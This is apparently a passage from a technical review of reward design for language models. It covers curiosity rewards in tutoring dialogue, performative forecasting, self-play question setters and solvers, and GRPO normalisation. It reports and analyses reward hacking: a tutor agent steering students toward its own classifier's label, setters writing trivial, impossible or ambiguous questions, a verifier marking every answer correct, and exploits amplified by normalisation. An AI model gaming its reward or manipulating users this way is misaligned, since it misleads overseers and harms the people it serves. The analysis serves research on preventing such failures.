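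Training worked better when the model only had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues could check each answer by running the edited prompt, and the improvement carried over to new types of prompt. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so they found no evidence that the model used private knowledge of itself. They also found that natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions are rewarded through reconstruction, did not help a predictor judge the effects of edits.

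### Making a user easier to predict

Some rewards encourage a dialogue agent to learn about the person it is talking to. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a teaching agent with simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a frozen classifier read the conversation and estimated the probability that the student belonged to each type. The agent earned a bonus based on that estimate, in addition to the usual reward for lesson quality.

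The researchers compared several bonuses. An accuracy bonus depends on the probability the classifier gives to the student's true type, while a certainty bonus depends only on how confident the classifier is, whether or not it is right. The belief-change bonus is the KL divergence between the classifier's new estimate and its previous one. The table shows how often each agent beat one trained without a bonus when another language model compared their conversations. The first three columns compare how well the agents adapted to the student's preference, and the last compares overall conversation quality.

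| Bonus | All students | Prefer stories | Prefer hands-on | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | 75% | 94% | 57% | 40% |
| Rise in log accuracy | 74% | 95% | 54% | 58% |
| Accuracy at every turn | 63% | 67% | 60% | 41% |
| Belief change | 74% | 67% | 82% | 33% |
| Certainty at every turn | 48% | 0.5% | 96% | 65% |

The agent rewarded for certainty treated students as though they preferred hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". In one conversation, the student began by saying it loved stories and games. The teacher replied, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and proposed building experiments. The student then said it learned best by doing.

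With two equally common types of student, a policy that steers everyone towards hands-on activities can make the classifier certain every time and so earn the full certainty bonus. The accuracy bonus is harder to exploit this way. If the classifier is certain that everyone prefers hands-on activities, the bonus is 0.5 for half of the students and −0.5 for the rest, which averages 0. Wan and colleagues also blame the main reward, which ignored each student's preference.

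This is an observed case of reward hacking that a developer could easily have missed. The average score for adapting to students was 48%, which looks like no effect but combines near-total failure on one type of student with near-total success on the other. The quality judge also preferred the certainty-trained agent to every alternative in the comparison.

Rewarding accuracy at every turn also made conversations grow longer during training. If the classifier gives the true type a probability of 90%, each turn gives a reward of 0.4, so 20 turns give twice as much reward as 10. A bonus for the change in accuracy avoids this, because the changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, however long the conversation is.

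Rewarding the rise in certainty would fix the length problem in the same way, but the agent would still get more reward by steering each conversation so that the classifier ends up certain. Wan and colleagues cite the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that guarantee can fail here for the same reason as with game agents, because the potential at the end of an episode does not cancel.

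The belief-change bonus also has a weakness in principle, because KL divergence is never negative. If the classifier's probability moves from 50% to 90% and back, the agent receives bonuses of 0.53 and 0.74 bits, even though the probability is unchanged overall. An agent could collect these bonuses repeatedly by encouraging contradictory replies. Wan and colleagues don't report this happening.

The accuracy bonus was easy to compute because the researchers had assigned each simulated student a type. A real user has no such label, so a developer might infer one from what the user later says or chooses, which the agent can influence. In the conversation about stories and experiments, a label based on the student's later reply would have been "hands-on", and the accuracy bonus would have rewarded the teacher for changing the student's mind. This risk is an inference from the simulation, since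 Wan and colleagues tested no human users.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A forecast can also change what it predicts when people act on it, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability q that a bank will fail, and worried customers then withdraw their money, making the actual probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8q. The table shows three possible forecasts.

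| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 96% | 87% | 0.66 |

Only the 50% forecast is accurate once people have read it, but it has the highest loss of the three because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. A forecaster rewarded for low loss would publish either 4% or 96%, which are close to the best choices available. Both forecasts are wrong, but each makes the outcome easier to predict. Both also earn the same reward, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose the one that leaves the bank likely to survive.

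Log-loss is normally a safe way to score forecasts, since the best strategy is to report the true probability. That result assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, a forecaster can sometimes lower its expected loss by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable. This incentive exists in theory, but that doesn't show that any trained forecaster has followed it.

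Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict even when the forecaster isn't rewarded for influencing them. Suppose a company repeatedly retrains its forecaster to match the failure rate among similar banks. It first publishes a forecast of 10%, and 18% of the banks fail. It then publishes 18%, and 24% fail. The figures keep climbing towards 50% because each round of retraining uses outcomes that earlier forecasts affected. This is an example of auto-induced distribution shift, in which a learning system changes the data it later encounters.

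In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing the predictor's incentive to influence events. Their predictor would estimate the probability of statements about the world from a fixed dataset and a prior, which is the set of probabilities it starts with before seeing the data. Its training would never depend on what happened after anyone used a prediction, a requirement they call consequence invariance. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would not reward it for favoring one effect over another.

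In the bank example, this would remove the reward for choosing 4% or 96%. It would also rule out the cycle of retraining, but a forecaster that never learns from later events becomes out of date. Retraining it on those events would mean using data that its own forecasts may have influenced.

Bengio and colleagues also argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and such predictors should be rare among all those that training could produce. Training also doesn't directly favor these predictors if it doesn't reward the consequences of predictions. The conclusion depends on these assumptions, and the design is incomplete. For example, one step must separate facts about the world from claims people have made, and the paper gives requirements for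 that step but no full algorithm.

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome can cause harm by answering honestly. Suppose a bank's customers ignore any forecast that puts its chance of failure below 50% and panic at anything higher, and that the bank has a 5% chance of failing if they ignore the forecast and a 95% chance if they panic. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be accurate, and honesty alone gives no reason to choose the one that makes failure less likely.

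Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that compares the predicted risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of harm to the chance of no harm. If the bank had a 50% chance of failing with the forecast published and a 20% chance without it, the difference would be about 1.4, and the system would withhold the forecast if its threshold were below that. Both risk estimates come from the same predictor, so the guardrail is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of how people will react.

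## When the policy chooses the problems

A policy can also influence how predictable an answer is by writing the question. In self-play training for language models, a setter writes questions and a solver answers them. Often one model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. The method is attractive because good questions with reliable answers are scarce. A typical round works as follows:

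1. The setter writes a question, often with a reference answer.
2. The solver answers it several times.
3. A checker marks each answer by comparing it with the reference or with the solver's own most common answer, or by running a program.
4. The solver receives a reward for each answer marked correct.
5. The setter receives a reward calculated from the success rate s, the share of answers marked correct.

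Here the solver is the predictor and the correct answer is the target, so s measures how well the solver predicted that answer. Most designers want questions at the edge of the solver's ability, because the solver learns little from questions it always or never gets right.

### What the setter is rewarded for

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, reward the setter with minus the solver's average reward, so the setter's reward rises as the solver's falls. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, use 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, which ranks questions in the same order. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give the setter a reward of 1 for any intermediate success rate and 0 if the question was too easy or too hard.

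Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, reward the variance of the solver's marks. If every answer scores 1 or 0, the variance is s(1 − s), which peaks at 0.25 when s is 0.5. The setter receives

exp( −(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, use a narrower bell curve based on s itself:

exp( −(s − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6

and set the reward to 0 when s is 0 or 1. R-Zero, an earlier method, uses 1 − 2·|s − 0.5| minus a penalty for repeated questions. The table compares these rewards at five success rates. It assumes marks of 0 or 1 for Language Self-Play and leaves out R-Zero's repetition penalty.

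| Method | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Search Self-play | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| SPELL | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |

### Trivial questions

A setter rewarded for the solver's success would ask only questions that the solver always gets right. None of these formulas rewards the setter that way, but something similar happened while Yang and colleagues were developing SPELL. They trained one model to write questions about long documents, answer them, and verify whether each answer matched the reference. In exploratory runs without a record of past questions, the setter kept asking similar, trivial questions about the same document, which kept the success rate high.

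They give no measurements for this, and their final formula would not reward it, since a question the solver always gets right earns 0. The shared weights may partly explain it, because an update that rewards correct answers can also change which questions the model writes.

The remedy was to show the setter the last three solvable questions, with their answers and source documents, and ask for a new, harder one. Removing this memory from the final system lowered the average score on long-document tests from 47.2 to 44.3. Most of the loss came from tests that require combining facts from several passages. Question difficulty, as measured by a stronger outside model, also became erratic.

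Yang and colleagues report that the verifier failed differently, as its errors built up until it marked every answer correct. It judged each answer eight times and was rewarded for each judgement that matched the majority of the eight, so marking everything correct earned the full reward. Once every answer is marked correct, every question has a success rate of 1, and the setter's reward carries no information either.

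To prevent this, they trained the verifier only on questions where a simple text match could confirm its majority vote. The full system scored 47.2, compared with 46.8 with an untrained verifier and 45.7 with a verifier trained without the text-match check. The differences are small, but they suggest that training a verifier on its own unchecked votes can be worse than not training it.

### Nonsense and impossible requests

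When the reward rises with failure, the best question is one that nobody can answer. Lu and colleagues say that a setter could easily hack their basic game by constantly writing incorrect questions. In their method, the setter starts from a known answer and uses a search engine to build a question that leads to it. The question then has to pass two checks:

1. Simple rules reject questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the setter wrote without searching.
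2. The solver reads the pages the setter found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and answers without searching. If it gets the answer wrong, the question is discarded.

The solver tries a question using its own searches only after the question passes the check with documents. That check removes questions whose answer doesn't follow from the evidence, but it doesn't require the answer to be unique. Suppose the question is "Which physicist won a Nobel Prize in the 1920s?" and the setter's pages mention only Niels Bohr. The solver passes the check by naming Bohr. When it searches for itself, it may name Einstein, which is also correct but counts as wrong. If it names Bohr one time in ten, the setter earns 0.9. This exploit follows from the design, though the check would still block the cruder one that worried Lu and colleagues.

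Language Self-Play relies partly on a KL penalty, which Kuba and colleagues say stops the setter from producing meaningless text. However, the penalty does little to discourage impossible requests, because they can be fluent. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's queries are impossible requests, one in a million is gibberish, and the solver succeeds half the time on the rest. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a fixed solver, the setter's best policy multiplies the odds of either kind of unanswerable query, relative to an ordinary one, by e⁵, or about 148. Impossible requests then make up 60% of its queries, while gibberish stays below 0.01%.

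The published queries fit this pattern. After 500 iterations, the setter generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. Three examples can't establish a trend, but the last two are hard mainly because they are unreasonable.

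Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". The solver could also exploit the reward. With one preference reward model, it commonly answered most queries in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful. The reference model therefore gave both players an extra score from 0 to 7, based on whether the request was clear and the response useful. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

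The benchmark results provide little support for the extra score. The model trained with the score won 40.6% of comparisons against the original model, and the one trained without it won 40.1%. A model trained on real instructions won 40.9%. These experiments also used a different reward model from the one that had favoured Python, so they did not test whether the score prevents the failure it was added to fix.

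### Questions with no determinate answer

A reward for variance can be as high for an ambiguous question as for a difficult one. Suppose the solver gets a difficult multiplication right half the time. The setter also asks whether a company had a good year if its sales rose but its profits fell, and records "yes" as the reference answer. The solver says "yes" half the time. Both questions have a success rate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so SPICE gives both the maximum reward of 1. No formula based only on which answers were marked right or wrong can distinguish the two questions.

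With training, the rewards for the two questions would diverge. Practice on similar multiplications might raise the success rate to 0.95, and the SPICE reward would fall to 0.13. But practice on vague questions doesn't help the solver with the next one if its reference answer is arbitrary. The success rate stays near 0.5 and the setter keeps earning the full reward, much as an agent in front of a noisy TV keeps earning reward from the static. The solver's updates are also largest when half its answers are right, so the largest updates would come from questions where it is guessing.

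Yang and colleagues argue that bell-curve rewards protect against bad reference answers. The solver's success rate should be near 0 if it has to guess and near 1 if it consistently agrees with a wrong reference, and the setter earns little in both cases. This argument makes sense for free-form answers, where a lucky guess is rare, but it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, which both SPELL and SPICE use. With four options and eight attempts, pure guessing earns the setter an average of 0.38 under SPELL's formula and 0.68 under SPICE's, compared with 0.68 and 0.91 for a learnable question with a true success rate of 50%.

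SPICE takes its reference answers from documents, which makes it harder for the setter to invent facts, but the solver doesn't see the document. A question such as "How many people did the company employ?" may have a clear answer in the document, but the solver can only guess if the question doesn't name the company. SPICE prompts the setter to write questions that can be solved without the document, but the automatic check covers only their format, with a reward of −0.1 for failing it.

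One experiment in SPICE puts an upper limit on the share of ambiguous questions. Liu and colleagues took the setter from step 200 of training and tested later versions of the solver on its questions. The success rate rose from 55% to 85%. If the solver could get ambiguous questions right at most half the time, at most 30% of these questions could have been ambiguous. The reverse test, which gave the step-200 solver questions from later setters, is less informative. The success rate fell from 55% to 35%, but the questions could have become either harder or vaguer. Training raised the average benchmark score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 35.8% to 44.9%, so many of the questions must have been useful.

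Self-Questioning Language Models is more exposed in principle. On arithmetic and algebra, the method has no reference answer and marks the solver's answers by majority vote. Almost any disagreement among those answers therefore earns the setter the full reward, whatever its cause. By step 20, the setter was writing problems such as 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which Chen and colleagues present as more challenging. The answer is 235.6923…, so two correct answers rounded differently could count as a disagreement unless the comparison allows for rounding.

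For programming, the setter writes five unit tests and earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. A setter could earn this every time by writing four correct tests and one wrong one, since a correct program would pass only the four. Chen and colleagues did see accuracy improve on three-digit multiplication, from 79.1% to 94.8%. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, but a control that rewarded only the answer's format reached 55.3%.

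### Drift in long runs

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without outside information tends to stall. Mistakes in generated questions and answers compound as the model trains on them, and a setter that knows only what the solver knows has trouble challenging it.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of drift in R-Zero. A score for the variety of two-word phrases in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose only as the questions became extremely long. Yu and colleagues call this reward hacking, because longer questions contain more distinct phrases and can appear harder without requiring deeper reasoning. The questions did become harder for a fixed model to answer, but Yu and colleagues did not separate the effect of length from the effect of the reasoning required.

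R-Few uses the same formula as R-Zero and adds a small amount of human data. The setter sees up to five human-written questions each time it writes a new one, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. The human questions come from a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. Question length and variety stayed stable. The table gives average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

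| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |

The solver also trained directly on the human questions, so the higher scores don't show how much a better setter contributed. The stable length and variety are better evidence that the examples kept the setter from drifting. SPICE, which uses documents instead of human-written questions, did better than the 5% version on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

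Human examples can also broaden a setter's questions before any training. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the two models with the most varied questions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, produced the equivalent of about 11 and 12 kinds. Prompting with a whole dataset of human examples gave 29, more than the 20 in the dataset itself. Prompting with one example at a time added less variety. These figures measure variety, and a varied set can still include many vague or badly posed questions.

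### Theorem proving

In Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, every statement has an exact meaning and a program checks each proof, so the solver can't succeed by guessing what the setter had in mind. A setter rewarded for the solver's failures can still earn reward by posing false statements, which the solver can never prove. Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play method for programming tasks, avoids the equivalent problem by giving the setter a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, only when the solver succeeds at least once.

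A true and provable statement can still be useless. Suppose a setter joins seven unrelated facts into one theorem, and the solver can prove each fact 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the solver proves the whole theorem with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%. A reward for intermediate difficulty would be near its maximum, even though the solver has nearly mastered every part.

Something like this happens in practice. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) write that setters in experiments tend to produce artificially complex theorems that are not fundamental. They model mathematics as a graph of related theorems and prove that, if the graph is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the setter moves through the graph at random. This result depends on their assumptions about the graph and about what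 a trained prover can do. To steer the setter away from contrived theorems, they propose a measure of diversity based on how similar neighbouring theorems are in the graph.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) introduces SGS, a method that starts from a fixed set of hard theorems and shows the setter the ones that the solver hasn't yet proved. The same language model also acts as a guide that scores the quality of the setter's statements. When the researchers removed either the link to unsolved theorems or the guide, the setter collapsed to degenerate problems that didn't help the solver with the original set, so a proof checker alone was not enough. A setter might in principle learn to exploit the guide's score too, since it is still a model's judgement.

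The solver can also cause the setter to fail. If the solver produces nearly the same proof on every attempt at a question, it tends to succeed on all of its attempts or none. Few questions then have an intermediate success rate, so the setter gets little information about which ones are useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports that this loss of variety can leave the setter with too little training signal, which makes the choice of the solver's reward critical in long runs.

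*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the success rate with a more direct estimate of usefulness. The setter starts from a seed theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. The setter's reward is the cosine similarity between the weight update that the new theorem would produce in the solver and the update from the seed's verified proof. Even a hard theorem would earn nothing if its update pointed in an unrelated direction.

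A setter could exploit this reward in a different way, by restating the seed. The copy would produce nearly the same update and so earn a similarity close to 1. One version of the method multiplies the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differs from the seed, which should discourage copying. The researchers compare both versions with rewards based on difficulty alone and with the SGS reward, using 3,323 target theorems. They run each method only once, so small differences in the results could be due to chance.

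## Difficulty normalisation and other corrections

A success rate or a prediction error depends on both what the policy contributed and how hard the item was. A policy that can choose its items can therefore earn reward through that choice alone. Difficulty normalisation is meant to prevent this by comparing each score with a measure of how predictable the target was without the policy's contribution.

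Let L₀ be the predictor's loss on an item without the policy's contribution, L the loss with it, and F an estimate of the noise floor. The table lists five common corrections. In the third row, a₀ and a are the predictor's accuracies without and with the contribution, as in normalised simulatability gain.

| Correction | Reward | Bias it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a baseline | L₀ − L | Credit for items that were easy anyway | The policy can't raise L₀, and a nat is worth the same on every item |
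| Divide by the baseline | (L₀ − L) / L₀ | Larger gains on items with larger losses | L₀ is well above zero, and the policy could remove all of it |
| Take the share of the possible gain | (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀) | Small gains on items already near the top score | A perfect score is possible |
| Subtract a noise floor | L − F | Surprise reward for noise | F is right for each item |
| Standardise within a group | (r − mean) / standard deviation | Differences between prompts in level and spread | The spread reflects quality and not noise |

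*Beyond Imitation* (2025) rewards a policy with the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives to the policy's text. As a baseline, it subtracts the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through the fine-tuning. Without the baseline, win rates often fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. The bias here was towards short outputs, as in He and colleagues' experiments with plain probability. Each added token lowers both models' log-probabilities, so subtracting the baseline cancels most of the effect.

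A baseline can also remove credit for help that is too general. In the story-writing task of Gurung and Lapata, a plan might lower the loss by including something true of almost any chapter, such as that the chapter is interesting. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* therefore compares the plan's effect on the real next chapter with its effect on another chapter picked at random. If a plan lowered the loss by 60 nats on the real chapter and 50 on the other one, a simple difference would give it credit for only 10.

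### An easy item and a hard item

These corrections can score the same result differently. Suppose the policy's contribution lowers the loss from 0.10 to 0.05 nats on an easy item and from 3.0 to 2.5 nats on a hard one.

| Measure | Easy item | Hard item | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target afterwards | 95% | 8% | Easy |
| Fall in loss, in nats | 0.05 | 0.5 | Hard |
| Proportional fall in loss | 50% | 17% | Easy |
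| Share of the possible gain in probability | 49% | 3% | Easy |
| Share of the loss above the noise floor, with floors of 0.04 and 2.4 | 83% | 83% | Neither |

Raw accuracy gives the easy item the higher reward. Subtracting the baseline reverses this and gives the hard item ten times the reward. Dividing that difference by the baseline gives the easy item the higher reward again. Under this proportional reward, a policy that chose its own items could make a useless improvement, such as halving a loss of 0.001 nats, and earn 50%.

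The right measure depends on what the designers want. If they want to compress text, saving 0.5 nats is ten times as good as saving 0.05, and subtraction isn't biased. To measure how much of the learnable structure the policy has captured, they need the last row. But the floors in that row are invented, and nobody knows the floors for real text. If the hard item's floor were zero, its share would fall back to 17%.

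No published experiment seems to compare subtraction, proportional gain and share of the possible gain on the same reward with everything else held fixed.

### When the baseline makes no difference

In many training runs, the choice between subtracting L₀ and dividing by it has no effect. All the outputs in a GRPO group share the same L₀, so standardisation cancels both a subtracted baseline, as with RLP, and a division by L₀. *OPERA* (2026) rewards reasoning that lowers the perplexity of a reference answer, and it ranks perplexity relative to the group because some prompts are harder whatever the policy writes.

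Without the standardisation, dividing by L₀ does matter. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy again weights each output by exp(reward/β). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting a baseline from every reward changes only this constant, but dividing every reward by L₀ has the same effect as multiplying β by L₀. For the items above, this would triple the KL penalty on the hard item and cut it to a tenth on the easy one.

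Clipping also stops the baseline from cancelling. *RLPR* (2025) subtracts the probability of the reference answer without reasoning from its probability with reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.6 without reasoning, and four chains of thought give it 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, so training no longer distinguishes a chain of thought that halves the probability from one that leaves it unchanged. *RLPR* reports that the correction makes training more stable. The thresholds in Gurung and Lapata's reward have a similar effect, because they apply to the proportional gain before GRPO computes advantages.

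### GRPO's difficulty weighting

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a difficulty correction too, and it gives some prompts more weight than others. Suppose an output earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the policy solves the prompt with probability p. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so the division gives the prompt a weight of

w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

A prompt the policy solves half the time has a weight of 2.0, while one it solves 95% or 5% of the time has a weight of 4.6.

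Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a "question-level difficulty bias". They point out that reinforcement learning usually standardises over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike, while GRPO standardises separately for each question. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. It used fewer tokens without losing accuracy. But it also drops a division by output length, which had been encouraging long wrong answers, so the savings are weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

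Even with the weight of 4.6, GRPO learns most from evenly split prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the weight applies to each unit of improvement in the success rate, and training on a prompt near 0% or 100% yields little improvement. Without the division, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0475 at 95%. With the division, it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 and 0.22 at the same success rates. The division therefore narrows the gap from about five to one to a little over two to one.

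Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because all eight outputs on such a problem often get the same reward, and the problem then contributes nothing to the GRPO update. This happened on 44% of the Big-Math problems. Identical rewards also become more common as a policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of outputs with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

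This arithmetic may help explain why, in the majority-voting experiments by He and colleagues, runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed sooner than runs with 8 or fewer. When 95% of a policy's answers agree, a group of 8 is unanimous 66% of the time, but a group of 32 is unanimous only 19% of the time. Larger groups therefore keep pushing the policy towards its most common answer for longer.

Extra weight on the extremes can also be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning on one problem didn't affect the others, whereas in a language model it would.

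Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way of choosing the step size. For right-or-wrong rewards, they show that the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply the slope of its objective can change. Where the slope can change quickly, a large step may overshoot, and the division shortens the step on those prompts. They prove that this speeds up training, assuming that each question has exactly one correct output and that learning on one prompt does not interfere with learning on another.

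They also tested the idea on mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, standardising per prompt did better than standardising across prompts or not standardising. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when prompts differed most in variance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they could not statistically distinguish the three approaches.

Other comparisons also give conflicting results. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's and not dividing. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, got clearly better accuracy from 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *When2Think* (2026) also favours normalising over the batch, arguing that per-prompt normalisation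 hides differences in difficulty between problems and can give too little credit to long, successful reasoning on a hard problem.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and documents. When it normalised over the whole batch, the difficulty of each query dominated the advantages and the model learned almost nothing. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation worked best.

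### When the denominator is tiny

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When the rewards are prediction errors rather than right-or-wrong scores, this can turn tiny differences into large updates. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both end up with advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Replacing the division with a fixed scaling factor led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. However, the policy was training on those same rewards, so the comparison can't show whether the division had encouraged hacking.

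*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the problem by splitting each reward into true quality plus noise. Suppose true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the predictor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise then makes up 96% of the variance in the rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that variation up to a standard deviation of 1. In the paper's experiments with a preference reward model, dropping the division improved both output quality and variety. It made little difference with noise-free right-or-wrong rewards.

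The same thing can happen within a single output. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives different tokens of a response different advantages, and reports that dividing by the standard deviation across responses can hurt performance because it sometimes becomes extremely small.

Dividing by a tiny denominator can also turn a minor weakness in a reward into an exploit. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this in image generation, where a reward model often gives nearly identical scores to every image in a group. The division magnifies the differences between scores, and training then reinforces whatever produced them. *Pref-GRPO* calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in training to it.

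The case closest to a prediction reward comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which reports that such rewards caused language model agents trained with GRPO to collapse. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next and received a small bonus, scaled by a coefficient, for being right. The software standardised rewards over every step of every attempt in a group, up to about 200 values. Wherever only the bonus varied, dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the coefficient, so a small coefficient did not limit the bonus's influence as the designers would expect.

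The resulting advantages had sizes of 5 to 9. In a pool of n values, an advantage can't exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is about 14 for 200 values and 1.5 for four. Standardising one score per attempt over the four attempts therefore could not have produced them.

GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant would limit the amplification. With a constant of 0.1, the top advantage in the closely spaced group above would be about 0.35, compared with 0.98 in the widely spaced one. The designer would then have to decide how large a difference in reward is meaningful, which standardising seemed to make unnecessary.

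Proportional measures have the same weakness. If L₀ is 0.001 nats and the policy's text raises the loss to 0.01, the loss has risen by only 0.009 nats but the reward is −900%. If a predictor gets 49 of 50 test questions right without an explanation, the share of the possible gain is 0 or 1 depending on the one remaining question.

### Does zero-sum normalisation prevent reward hacking?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, make a stronger claim for group normalisation, which is that it prevents reward hacking. Their method adds a bonus or penalty to each token's advantage, with more weight where the policy is uncertain. It then standardises again over all the tokens in the group, so that the advantages sum to zero and have a variance of 1. They argue that if the policy inflates one token's advantage, the advantages of other tokens must fall by the same total, so the policy can only move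 credit between tokens.

The advantages sum to zero, but training can still reinforce an exploit because it raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first got its reward through an exploit. Their advantages are about 1.47, 0.29, −0.59 and −1.18, so training reinforces the exploit most.

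*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that GRPO's advantage strictly increases with the reward within a group. Recentring and rescaling the rewards don't change their ranking, so an output with a higher reward always gets a higher advantage, however bad it is in ways the reward doesn't measure. An exploit that raises the reward becomes more common with each update, even though the group's advantages sum to zero, until every output in the group uses it. The rewards are then equal and the updates stop.

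Yu and colleagues are right that normalisation limits how much a single output can gain. An exploit that scored a million points would get no larger an update than one that barely beat the other outputs. This guards against sudden jumps, but an exploit can still take over gradually.

A more relevant safeguard in *ERPO* is that the sign of the token-level term depends on whether the output as a whole did better or worse than its group. Tokens that the policy has become more confident about therefore lose credit if they lead to a wrong answer. But if the checker accepts a bad answer, the sign is positive and the confident tokens in that answer earn extra credit.

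Yu and colleagues' experiments don't test the claim, because they did not include a reward that the policy could exploit. They trained three sizes of Qwen model using a program that checks mathematics answers, and reported accuracy, output length and entropy. The largest model's average accuracy rose from 19.4% with GRPO to 20.7% with their method. *PAPO* found evidence against the claim: rewards based only on judging the reasoning steps led to reward hacking under GRPO, even with group normalisation.

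### Movable baselines and unknown floors

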